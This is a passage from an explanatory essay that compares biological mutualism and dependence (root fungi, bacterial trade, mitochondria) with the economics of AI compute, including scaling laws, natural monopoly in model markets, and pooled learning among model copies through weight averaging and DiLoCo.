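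Bisot and colleagues tracked the exchange over time with a robot that photographed fungi growing from carrot roots, typically every two hours. They used the volume of a fungus's threads to estimate how much carbon it had received, because the volume determines how much carbon the threads take to build. They used the threads' surface area to estimate how much phosphorus the fungus had delivered, because the threads absorb phosphorus through their surface. The exchange varied considerably, but on average the fungi delivered phosphorus roughly in proportion to the carbon they received. This is consistent with reciprocal rewards but does not demonstrate partner choice, because each fungus grew with one host and no rivals.

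Partner choice may not be necessary for a stable mutualism. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, simulated one plant and one fungus that cannot switch partners during their lives. In each of ten time steps, each organism gathers carbon and phosphorus, trades some with the other, and grows by the amount of whichever resource it has less of.

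Suppose both start at size 1. The plant gathers 1 unit of carbon and 0.1 of phosphorus, while the fungus gathers 1 unit of phosphorus and no carbon. Without trade, the plant grows by 0.1 and the fungus doesn't grow at all. If the plant gives 40 percent of its carbon and the fungus gives half its phosphorus, the plant grows by 0.6 and the fungus by 0.4.

If the fungus gives only 20 percent of its phosphorus, it still grows by 0.4, because carbon is what limits it, but the plant grows by only 0.3. In the next step, the smaller plant supplies 0.52 units of carbon instead of 0.64. The fungus then reaches a size of 1.92, compared with the 2.04 it would have reached by giving more. Cheating hurts the fungus because its carbon supply depends on the plant's growth.

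Grasso and colleagues let the trading strategies evolve under 231 combinations of how well the plant could gather phosphorus and the fungus could gather carbon. Stable mutualism evolved in 66 percent of them, while others led to parasitism or extinction. However, *Plant choice between arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal species* points out that several fungi usually share a plant's roots. A fungus that withholds phosphorus can then live on carbon the plant produces with the help of other fungi. Partner choice may therefore still matter in the wild.

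### Comparative advantage among bacteria

Partners can gain from trade when each specializes in what it can produce while giving up less of something else than the other would. Enyeart, Simpson and Ellington (2015), in *A microbial model of economic trading and comparative advantage*, applied this principle to a mathematical model of gene circuits that would make bacteria produce and share signaling molecules they need for growth. In one design, an experimenter sets the production rates by adding chemicals. In the other, the circuits regulate themselves through feedback. The model predicted that both partners could gain by specializing, especially in harsh conditions and when production did not burden the cells too much. They left testing in living bacteria to later work.

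In *Market forces determine the distribution of a leaky function*, Adkins-Jablonsky, Clark and colleagues (2021) did test comparative advantage in living bacteria, though with a different system. They used two strains of *Escherichia coli* that were identical except for a mutation that determined which food each could use. Both strains began with an antibiotic resistance gene that also protected neighboring cells by removing the antibiotic. Cells without the gene soon spread in both strains, because they benefited from this protection without the burden of carrying the gene.

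Cells with and without the gene coexisted for 500 generations. In 15 of 18 trials, the same strain lost resistance entirely and relied on the other for protection. The gene slowed both strains' growth equally when no antibiotic was present, so a difference in that effect cannot explain the result. But the strain that kept the gene was naturally more vulnerable to the antibiotic, so it had more to lose by giving the gene up and therefore a lower opportunity cost of staying resistant.

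The experiment supports comparative advantage as an explanation of which strain does a job. It is weaker evidence about mutual trade, because the protected strain did not have to provide anything in return. Based on a model, Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues suggest that a fairer division of labor could emerge if the strains shared several such functions.

Tasoff, Mee and Wang (2015), in *An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade*, studied a two-way exchange between two *E. coli* strains, one unable to make the amino acid phenylalanine and the other unable to make arginine. Neither could grow alone in a medium without amino acids, but together they grew by feeding each other. The researchers then made one strain export more arginine. As its exports increased, the mixed population grew faster up to a point and then more slowly, while the exporter's share of the population always fell.

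At a low level of extra export, the exporter's share dropped from 73 to 59 percent, but its population after 24 hours was 2.7 times as large. Whether natural selection favors this extra export depends on whether the strain benefits more from being numerous or from outnumbering its partner. Tasoff and colleagues also point out that a mutant exporting nothing could invade the partnership.

### How trade can create dependence

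A partner that can live alone may lose that ability over time. The Black Queen hypothesis explains how this can happen without cooperation when a useful function is leaky, meaning that some of its benefit reaches neighbors.

The original example is *Prochlorococcus*, a very abundant photosynthetic microbe in the open ocean. Its ancestors lost catalase, an enzyme that breaks down harmful hydrogen peroxide. They could survive without it because other microbes were already removing peroxide from the water. Researchers first attributed this protection to bacteria that feed on organic matter, but *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* suggests that competing photosynthetic microbes also helped.

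*Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* explains why some microbes keep the function. Losing it saves a cell energy, but this is an advantage only while there are enough helpers to supply the product. The helpers need not gain anything from those they help. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* therefore warns against treating dependence as evidence of cooperation.

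One-sided dependence can become mutual. *Emergence of Metabolite Provisioning as a By-Product of Evolved Biological Functions* describes how this can happen between two species that can each make everything they need at first. One loses a gene and comes to rely on the other's product. If the dependent species provides something useful in return, the exchange can intensify until neither can live without the other. According to *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis*, researchers have seen Black Queen dynamics evolve in the laboratory. When a community shares many leaky functions, a single lineage is unlikely to keep them all, so several lineages may end up depending on one another.

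Abilities can also decay when losing them brings no benefit. *A degenerative process underlying hierarchic transitions in evolution* (Deacon, 2022) starts with two organisms that each duplicate a function the other needs. Natural selection removes damaging mutations less strictly when a partner can make up for the damage, so each organism may lose a different function. Deacon argues that this dependence becomes irreversible and that selection then favors whatever keeps the partners together.

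One partner may also force the other to depend on it. Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues (2016), in *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*, suggest that an organism can get better terms by limiting its partner's direct access to a resource. This can sustain cooperation that would otherwise collapse, but it can leave the restricted partner better or worse off.

The drug designer's laboratory could become dependent in a similar way if it bought all its tests and let its own testing ability lapse. It could avoid this by storing a copy of its old testing model, whereas an organism keeps no copy of a gene it has lost.

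### Root fungi and mitochondria

Dependence alone does not produce fusion. Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi lack genes for making fatty acids and cannot complete their life cycle without a host plant. Modern species carry remnants of genes for breaking down plant cell walls, so their ancestors may have obtained some carbon without a host. Yet after more than 400 million years of partnership, the fungi and their host plants remain separate organisms.

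The fungi depend on the plants more than the plants depend on them, because plants can also absorb phosphorus through their own roots. The fungi need a host plant, but not a particular one. A fungus can connect to several plants, and each new plant picks up its fungi from the soil. During the Jurassic and Late Cretaceous, some plant lineages replaced these fungi entirely with newly evolved kinds.

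Mitochondria, the parts of a eukaryotic cell that release most of its usable energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Many of their ancestors' genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus. Mitochondria cannot live outside the cell, and nearly all eukaryotic cells need them. When a cell divides, its daughter cells inherit its mitochondria.

Joint inheritance changes which traits natural selection favors. Suppose a mild strain of a microbe releases 50 spores and lets its host plant produce ten seeds, while a harmful strain releases 100 spores but leaves the plant with five seeds. If the spores can infect other plants, the harmful strain may spread faster. If the microbe can spread only inside the seeds, the harmful strain reaches five new hosts and the mild one reaches ten, so the microbe does best when its host produces the most seeds.

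Even mitochondria don't have exactly the same evolutionary interests as the rest of the organism. In most animals and plants, offspring inherit mitochondria only from the mother, so male reproduction does nothing to spread mitochondrial genes. In some plants, mitochondrial genes prevent the production of pollen.

Partners can also depend on each other and travel together without becoming one body. Leafcutter ants and the fungus they farm cannot live without each other, and a young queen takes a piece of the fungus with her when she founds a colony. The fungus influences which leaves the ants collect, because foragers learn to avoid plants that harm it. But the ants and the fungus grow as separate organisms, and each makes its own reproductive cells.

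Fusion is thus more likely when neither partner can live alone or switch to another, and when each can reproduce only if the other does. Species that can leave, switch partners or spread separately can keep trading without fusing. Root fungi and mitochondria both provide large benefits, so gains from exchange cannot by themselves explain why only mitochondria became part of a larger individual. Deacon similarly argues that if synergy were enough to cause major transitions, they would be common, but only a handful have occurred in more than three billion years.

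## Returns to compute when one trained model runs as many copies

Every new surgeon has to go through medical school, but an AI developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. The research organization Epoch AI notes that developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. The training cost per task falls as the copies do more work, and human workforces have no equivalent source of increasing returns.

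### One large cost and many small ones

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a general-purpose model into three parts. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is very expensive but happens once. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as analyzing a hospital's treatment records, costs much less. Running it costs little per request. The same model can check computer code, edit prose and plan holidays, so its developer also has economies of scope.

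A market is a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve it at a lower total cost than two or more could. Economists call this condition subadditive cost. If C(q) is the cost of producing q units, cost is subadditive at an output Q when C(Q) is less than C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … for every way of dividing Q among two or more suppliers.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering a query costs $0.001. A single supplier can answer a trillion queries for $2 billion, half of it for training. If two suppliers train separate models and split the queries evenly, they spend a total of $3 billion. If the models are equally good, the extra $1 billion spent on training doesn't improve the answers.

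The saving from training one model instead of two shrinks as a share of total cost as usage grows. At 100 trillion queries, running costs would be $100 billion, and training a second model would raise total costs by about 1 percent, from $101 billion to $102 billion. The market would still be a natural monopoly by definition, but a second supplier could survive by being slightly more efficient at something else.

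Suppliers also save by batching, or processing many requests together. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve a whole batch. Suppose the reading takes 20 milliseconds, the calculation takes 0.1 milliseconds per request, and the chip does both at once. A single request then occupies the chip for 20 milliseconds per token. A batch of 200 also takes 20 milliseconds, or 0.1 per request. A batch of 400 takes 40 milliseconds, which is still 0.1 per request, but each user waits twice as long for a token. Each request also needs some memory of its own, which limits the size of a batch. Batching therefore gives a busy supplier a large advantage over a hobbyist, but little or none over a rival that can fill its own batches.

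### How training and inference combine

Epoch AI derives a formula for the returns to compute from two assumptions. One is that twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work. The output from T units of training compute and I units of inference compute is then f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute for a model trained with T units.

The other assumption is that developers can substitute one kind of compute for the other. For example, they can train a small model for unusually long so that it does the work of a larger one and costs less to run. Or they can save on training and let a weaker model make several attempts, then pick the best. If they divide training compute by x, they need xᶜ times as much inference compute to get the same output:

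f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ)

Now let x equal T. Training compute shrinks to one unit, so f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × Tᶜ. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to

I × Tᶜ

If both kinds of compute grow by a factor of k, output grows by a factor of k¹⁺ᶜ, so returns to scale are increasing whenever c is above zero. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, doubling both inputs quadruples output, because there is twice as much compute for running copies and each unit of that compute accomplishes twice as much.

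The formula also implies that training isn't really a fixed cost. A developer with a given stock of compute gets the most output by using a share c/(1 + c) of it for training, or half when c = 1. If developers follow this rule, their training budgets grow with demand. Training a second model then still takes a large share of compute, unlike in the example with 100 trillion queries.

### Two owners of one model

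Suppose there are four units of compute in total, half used for training and half for inference, and c = 1. Output depends on whether the owners share a model.

| Arrangement | Training compute behind each model | Inference compute | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two rivals with separate models | 1 | 1 each | 2 |
| Two owners running one licensed model | 2 | 1 each | 4 |

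Splitting the stock of compute equally between two rivals halves total output, because each rival has half the training compute and half the inference compute and so produces a quarter of what a single owner would. The loss is smaller when c is lower. At c = 0.5, the two rivals together produce about 71 percent of the single owner's output.

If both owners run the same licensed model, however, they lose nothing, even if their goals are opposed, because running a model in one place does not use it up elsewhere. Economists call this property non-rivalry. The gain in the formula comes from sharing the training, and unified control adds nothing to it. The drug designer and the drug tester could both be adaptations of one licensed model and still belong to separate laboratories that trade.

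The formula leaves out the transaction costs of licensing, and a developer may refuse to license its best model to a competitor. Rivals may then duplicate the training even though sharing one model would be cheaper.

Increasing returns could also matter over time. Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI systems manufacture chips and all output becomes new chips. If S is the stock of chips and q is the share used for training, then

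S′ = (1 − q) × S × Tᶜ and T′ = q × S

where S′ and T′ are rates of change. As chips accumulate, so does training, and the growth rate itself rises. Let c = 1 and q = ½, and compare two such economies, one of which starts with twice the chips and twice the accumulated training of the other. According to the equations, the larger economy becomes infinite when the smaller one has grown only about sixfold. Under ordinary exponential growth, the larger one would stay exactly twice as big.

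Epoch AI acknowledges that this model has many unrealistic assumptions, including that chips never wear out. But it suggests how a modest lead in compute could become decisive. That would strengthen the fifth premise of the argument for merger, that competition is strong enough to bring merger about. Smaller developers could try to keep up without merging by pooling their compute to train a common model.

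### Limits of the formula

Developers can substitute training for inference only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. Epoch AI shows that a trade-off that holds only while the ratio of training to inference stays within fixed bounds is enough for increasing returns, because a developer can expand both together.

Even so, the increasing returns must eventually end. Suppose a model uses a trillion arithmetic operations to produce a token. At c = 1, each doubling of training compute would halve that number, so after 40 doublings the model would need only about one operation per token. More training would presumably stop helping long before then. Epoch AI concludes that increasing returns last for a number of doublings that depends on the task. The second premise, that the gain keeps growing with size, may therefore hold over a wide range of sizes but not at every size.

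The formula also leaves out prices. A developer that doubles its output may have to sell it for less and pay more for chips. The supply of chips is concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in data centers.

The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work fits separate tasks, such as answering customers' questions, better than it fits research. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to speed up an assembly line. More engineers make faster progress, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes.

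### Scaling laws and pretraining loss

Much of the evidence on how models improve with training concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the calculation starts with the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct token in a test text. The average of these values is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gives it a probability of one has a loss of zero.

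In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found, as the podcast CoRecursive recounts, that loss falls as a power law in compute, in the amount of data and in the number of weights. For compute, loss is proportional to C⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute and b is a small positive number. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, for example from 3.00 to 2.67. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 2.38, a smaller improvement that requires ten times as much additional compute as the first. These scaling laws made large investments less risky because developers could predict the loss they would reach.

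In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year at the earlier rate and about 17 percent a year at the later rate.

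If compute had grown by the same factor each year, a power law would instead have predicted a slightly smaller drop in loss each year. But OpenAI plotted loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. The record is good evidence that pretraining still improves models, but it does not measure returns to scale.

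The sudden change in speed may also come from OpenAI catching up, in which case the steep fall may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample was small.

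Some improvements in training methods help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that raises the efficiency of small training runs by a factor of 1.1 and that of runs 100,000 times larger by a factor of 4. If many techniques work this way, the same chips would achieve less when divided among several developers than when used by one.

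### Why a small fall in loss can be worth a lot

Useful output can have increasing returns to compute even when loss has diminishing returns. If c = 1 in the formula, ten times as much training compute makes each unit of inference ten times as productive, even if the loss falls by only 11 percent.

This can happen because many tasks fail if any step goes wrong. Suppose a programming job has 100 steps, and a model makes independent errors that it cannot correct.

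| Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 4 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 2 percent | 13.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 36.6 percent |

Reducing the error rate from four errors per hundred steps to two removes more errors than reducing it from two to one, but the second reduction adds about twice as much to the chance of finishing the task. Further halvings eventually add less, because that chance can't exceed 100 percent. The benefit also grows with the number of copies, since one improvement to the weights helps all of them.

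Pretraining loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz likewise infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

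Loss can also improve faster than measured capability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that two capability indices did not show the sharp break seen in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each improvement in a model's quality adds less to what customers will pay than the one before. It justifies this by the general law of diminishing returns and does not test it. The assumption is plausible for tasks that models already do well, such as correcting spelling. It is less convincing for the 100-step job, which a better model can finish where the previous one nearly always failed. The value of further improvements probably depends on how many such tasks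 remain.

### Concentration and diffusion among developers

The natural monopoly argument implies that the market for models should become concentrated. It was concentrated at the end of 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products used OpenAI's models, together had 69 percent of the generative AI market and Google had 7 percent.

Within a year, rivals had caught up technically. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 laboratories had built models that outperformed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons, users could be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut its cost per unit of generated text by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs.

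Competition this fierce may not last. In the example with a trillion queries, two suppliers that charge $0.001 per query cover their running costs but never earn back the $1 billion each spent on training. To break even, both would have to charge $0.003, while a single supplier could charge $0.002. Korinek and Vipra note that online platforms also went through years of competition and losses before one or a few dominated.

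Rising training costs could speed up this process. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, that models in development would cost about $1 billion, and that the cost was heading for $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026 (cited in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). Few companies can spend that much. Yet in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a loss curve for its own series of models, so at least two companies were still paying for separate training.

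Theoretical work since 2024 has examined what might tip the market toward one supplier. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), use of a model produces data that improves it, which attracts more use. If this feedback is strong enough, the industry becomes a natural monopoly. This learning from use is a source of returns separate from the training cost. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, examine companies that build products on another company's model and learn to adapt it more cheaply with experience. That experience ties them to their supplier, but less so if they can reuse it with a rival's model. Neither result shows how strong these effects are in the real market.

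Evidence of diffusion is more direct. The Singapore report estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so anyone with enough chips can soon run something close to the best model without paying to train it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that such models are turning AI into a commodity. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched or exceeded the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure may understate the full cost, since published estimates usually leave out the experiments before the final training run. The paper also says that the returns to pretraining had begun a structural decline, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later record.

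Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one, makes it cheaper for competitors to catch up. Developers use it to make their own models cheaper to run, but a competitor can also use it on outputs it obtains as a customer. Suppose a second supplier could get a comparable model this way for $100 million. Two suppliers would then spend $2.1 billion to answer a trillion queries, only 5 percent more than one supplier would, so the market would still be a natural monopoly, but only by a small margin.

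A follower still needs an original model to copy, and someone has to pay to train it. According to Trammell, developers have so little protection from competitors that each new leader soon loses its customers to a better model. In some theories of economic growth, innovators invest only if they can expect a temporary monopoly. If followers catch up within months, a developer has only those months to earn back its training costs. Several developers could instead jointly pay for one model and compete to sell its services. They would avoid duplicating the training cost and remain independent.

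## Pooled learning among copies

Running many copies of one model spreads the cost of training it. The copies can also keep learning, each from different work. Pooled learning means combining what they learn so that every copy has it. If this works well, adding copies improves every copy. This would support the second premise of the argument for merger, that the gain keeps growing with size.

The advantage is clearest for rare events. Suppose a certain fault in a chemical plant occurs once in 10,000 working hours. An engineer who works 2,000 hours a year encounters it once every five years, on average. A fleet of 1,000 copies works 10,000 hours in 10 hours, so one of them encounters the fault about every 10 hours. In a week of continuous work, the fleet encounters it about 17 times, more than the engineer would in a career.

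### Why copies can average their weights

Copies can share what they learn by averaging their weights, but only if each weight does the same job in every copy. Two networks that start from different random weights might both learn to recognize a bird's head, but they would use different weights to do it. Averaging the two networks position by position would mix unrelated numbers. In copies of one trained network, every weight starts in the same role. Models that continue training from a common starting point also tend to stay similar enough for averaging to work, as Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*

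Let θ be the weights that all the copies start from, and let θᵢ be the weights of copy i after it has trained on its own data. With R copies, the new shared weights are

θ_new = θ + η × (1/R) × Σ(θᵢ − θ)

where η sets how far to move. If η is 1, the result is the plain average. Suppose one weight starts at 2.0 and four copies change it to 2.3, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.0. The average change is 0.2, so every copy continues with 2.2.

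Averaging also reduces noise. Each copy's change reflects both what is generally true and chance features of the data it saw. If those chance features are independent across copies, the noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of copies. A hundred copies reduce it to a tenth, and 10,000 to a hundredth.

However, averaging can obscure a rare lesson. If one copy in 1,000 encounters the fault in the chemical plant, averaging shrinks its adjustment to a thousandth of its original size. Adding the adjustments would preserve the lesson, but the total would contain about 32 times as much noise as one copy's adjustment. The fleet could instead save a record of the fault and train on it repeatedly, provided something flags the event as important.

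### Hinton's comparison with people

The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton considers this kind of sharing a major advantage of digital minds over people. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that exactly the same digital model can run on different machines. In remarks collected in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes, he says that people cannot average the connections in their brains because their neurons differ, so a teacher has to say or do something and the student has to work out how to do likewise.

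Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits each time they average, according to CEOInterviews, a site that collects quotations. Stellar Moments, which summarizes one of Hinton's lectures, puts a sentence at about 100 bits. On those figures, one exchange equals about 10 billion sentences. Digital copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, according to the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. The Stellar Moments summary puts Hinton's comparison at billions.

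These figures measure the size of the message, which can be much larger than the amount of new information in it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how separately owned computers trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Each participant processed about 12 million tokens between exchanges, then sent the largest 1.6 percent of its changes to the weights in compressed form, about 16 billion bits. The tokens themselves would take only about 210 million bits to send. Over the whole run, the updates cannot contain more information about the world than the text the participants used to compute them.

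Averaging therefore mainly saves study time. People can already send each other whole libraries in seconds, but the recipient still has to read them. A copy that receives an update gets some of the benefit of reading the material without having to read it.

The number of connections also affects how well digital minds and people learn. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton says that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and lives for 2 to 3 billion seconds, while a large language model has about a trillion connections but gets thousands of times more experience. He infers that brains have to extract as much as possible from each experience, while models have to fit a lot of experience into relatively few connections. Copies of a model may therefore share experience better than people do without necessarily learning more from each experience.

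### Averaging less often

Federated averaging applies the averaging rule to data on many devices, such as phones, when privacy or limited bandwidth prevents anyone from collecting the data in one place. Each device trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes in weights.

Ordinary training of a large model is also a kind of pooling, in which many chips process different text and combine their results after every step. This requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) this way would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections.

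DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication training", reduces the data that groups of chips exchange during training. Each group trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before the groups average their changes. The method also uses momentum, which carries part of each update's direction into the next.

Google's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require every group to finish at the same time. A central program combines the changes that have arrived and lets slow or broken groups catch up later. Models of up to 9 billion weights trained across eight groups performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 58 percent for a conventional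 system that could adjust to failures.

Pooling among a few large groups already works over long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198. In a separate comparison of trained models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1 percent with this method and 64.4 percent with conventional training.

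Pooling among many small groups works less well. Horoi and colleagues trained small language models, with 178 million weights, using the same total text and computation but different numbers of workers. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with conventional training. Their improved method, IsoLoCo, keeps a few strong directions of change from dominating the average.

| Workers | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
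|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4% | −1.4% |
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +3.9% |
| 128 | +16.5% | +9.7% |

Epoch AI estimates that going from one to eight groups with DiLoCo is like losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as conventional training for the same result. They would still match roughly 1,700 groups without the loss, so adding groups would help, but with decreasing returns.

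That extrapolation may be too optimistic, at least for small models. In experiments by Horoi and colleagues, going from one to eight workers raised DiLoCo's loss by 0.08, while going from 16 to 128 raised it by 0.35. However, the workers shared a fixed amount of text, so with 128 workers each had only two passages per step, and larger models tolerate more workers.

### Merging, distillation and shared notes

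Developers can also let copies specialize for a long time and combine them once at the end. A common method, task arithmetic, subtracts the starting weights from each specialist's weights, adds up the differences, scales the total and adds it to the starting weights. Horoi and colleagues point out that DiLoCo, in its simplest form, repeats this operation many times with shorter periods of separate training.

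Distillation works even between models with completely different designs, because the student model trains only on the teacher model's outputs. This is closer to how people teach than averaging is, but it is slower because the student has to train on every example.

Shared written memory is simpler still. If one copy discovers that a supplier's website rejects a certain date format, it can write this down for the others to read. A note can preserve a rare lesson that averaging would dilute, and a person can check or delete the note. But copies have to find and read the relevant notes each time they need them, and some skills are hard to put into words.

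### Learning on the job

The runs by Google, Horoi and colleagues, and Lidin and colleagues all pooled learning from text gathered in advance. A deployed fleet would have to learn from its own work, where it may be unclear what went well.

INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that Epoch AI describes, came closer to this. Copies of a model on more than 800 computers attempted reasoning problems. A program scored the attempts, and separate machines used the scores to update the model. In this type of training, copies can be several updates old, so they don't have to wait for the newest weights. The system also discarded groups of attempts that gave no reason to prefer one answer to another.

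This shows that a model can learn from what many copies do, but the problems had answers that a program could score immediately. A copy that advises a company on where to build a factory may not learn for years whether its advice was good, and even then other causes may explain the result. Pooling will probably be most useful in jobs where results come quickly and are easy to judge.

### A firm made of copies

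*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes how pooled learning might work across a whole company. The firm would copy its best AI workers, and teams that work well together, as often as its computing budget allowed. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could replace the company's managers and review every product.

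The firm would also create smaller, specialized versions by distillation. A copy that ran data centers might have detailed knowledge of every component. According to the essay, skills and tacit knowledge would probably differ more between versions than factual knowledge, because facts take up little space in a large model. A plumbing model might include physics because there would be little reason to leave it out.

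A central model would then reabsorb what the specialists had learned. The essay compares this to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. According to the essay, future systems should do better than averaging by using written summaries, exchanging internal states directly or making precise edits to weights. They would communicate with almost no misunderstanding and preserve every copy's tacit knowledge.

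The essay gives 25 percent confidence that this roughly describes how such firms will work. Copying is the best-supported part, since developers already run many copies of their models. Distillation also works today. The claim that a central model could reabsorb everything without loss goes well beyond the evidence from current methods, though better methods may appear.

### When more copies add little

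The noise in an averaged update falls with the square root of the number of copies, so each further reduction requires many more copies. Suppose the useful part of an update has size 1 and one copy's noise has size 10. Averaging across 100 copies reduces the noise to 1. Averaging across 10,000 reduces it to 0.1, which makes the average so accurate that more copies can hardly improve it.

Researchers measure this limit as the critical batch size, the largest amount of data that can go into one update before learning per token gets worse. Merrill, Arora and colleagues continued training saved versions of two open models with batches of different sizes (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025). The critical size was near zero at the start of training, then rose quickly and leveled off at about 4,096 documents. If each copy contributed four documents per update, about 1,000 copies would reach this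 limit.

The limit may rise with longer training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. Under this formula, a hundred times as much training data allows batches about nine times as large. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the leveling off they observed is consistent with such a formula.

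A fleet that has reached the limit for common tasks can still gain from encountering rare events more often. Ten thousand copies would see the fault in the chemical plant every hour instead of every 10 hours. But once the fleet has learned to handle the fault, seeing it more often is worth little. The second premise therefore holds only while a larger fleet would still learn important things sooner.

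### Specialists that have drifted apart

Suppose the drug designer and the drug tester begin as copies of one model. Training raises one of the designer's weights from 1.0 to 1.4 and lowers the same weight in the tester to 0.6. Averaging the two models returns the weight to 1.0, which erases both changes. Researchers call such conflicts interference. A merged model often performs worse on each task than the specialist for that task, and the problem grows as more models are merged and as they train separately for longer.

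One remedy, called TIES, drops small changes and then, for each weight, averages only the changes that go in the majority's direction. This avoids some cancellation but discards what the minority learned. When Horoi and colleagues tried it in DiLoCo, it did no better than ordinary averaging.

Training the central model on the specialists' data or outputs avoids averaging their weights, but it can make the model forget earlier skills. Developers can limit forgetting by mixing in earlier training data. For example, Lidin and colleagues replayed ordinary web text as about a quarter of the data in the last phase of pretraining. Replay takes extra compute, and a firm that kept reabsorbing specialists would have to do it repeatedly.

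Copies that specialize deeply have more to teach one another than copies that remain similar, but they are harder to combine. A firm may therefore do better to keep some specialists separate and let them exchange results.

### Data that owners keep

Some lessons never reach the pool because their owners won't share them. According to the automated-firm essay, data will become more valuable once skilled labor is easy to copy. General Motors could copy a good engineer, for example, but would still lack Tesla's driving data.

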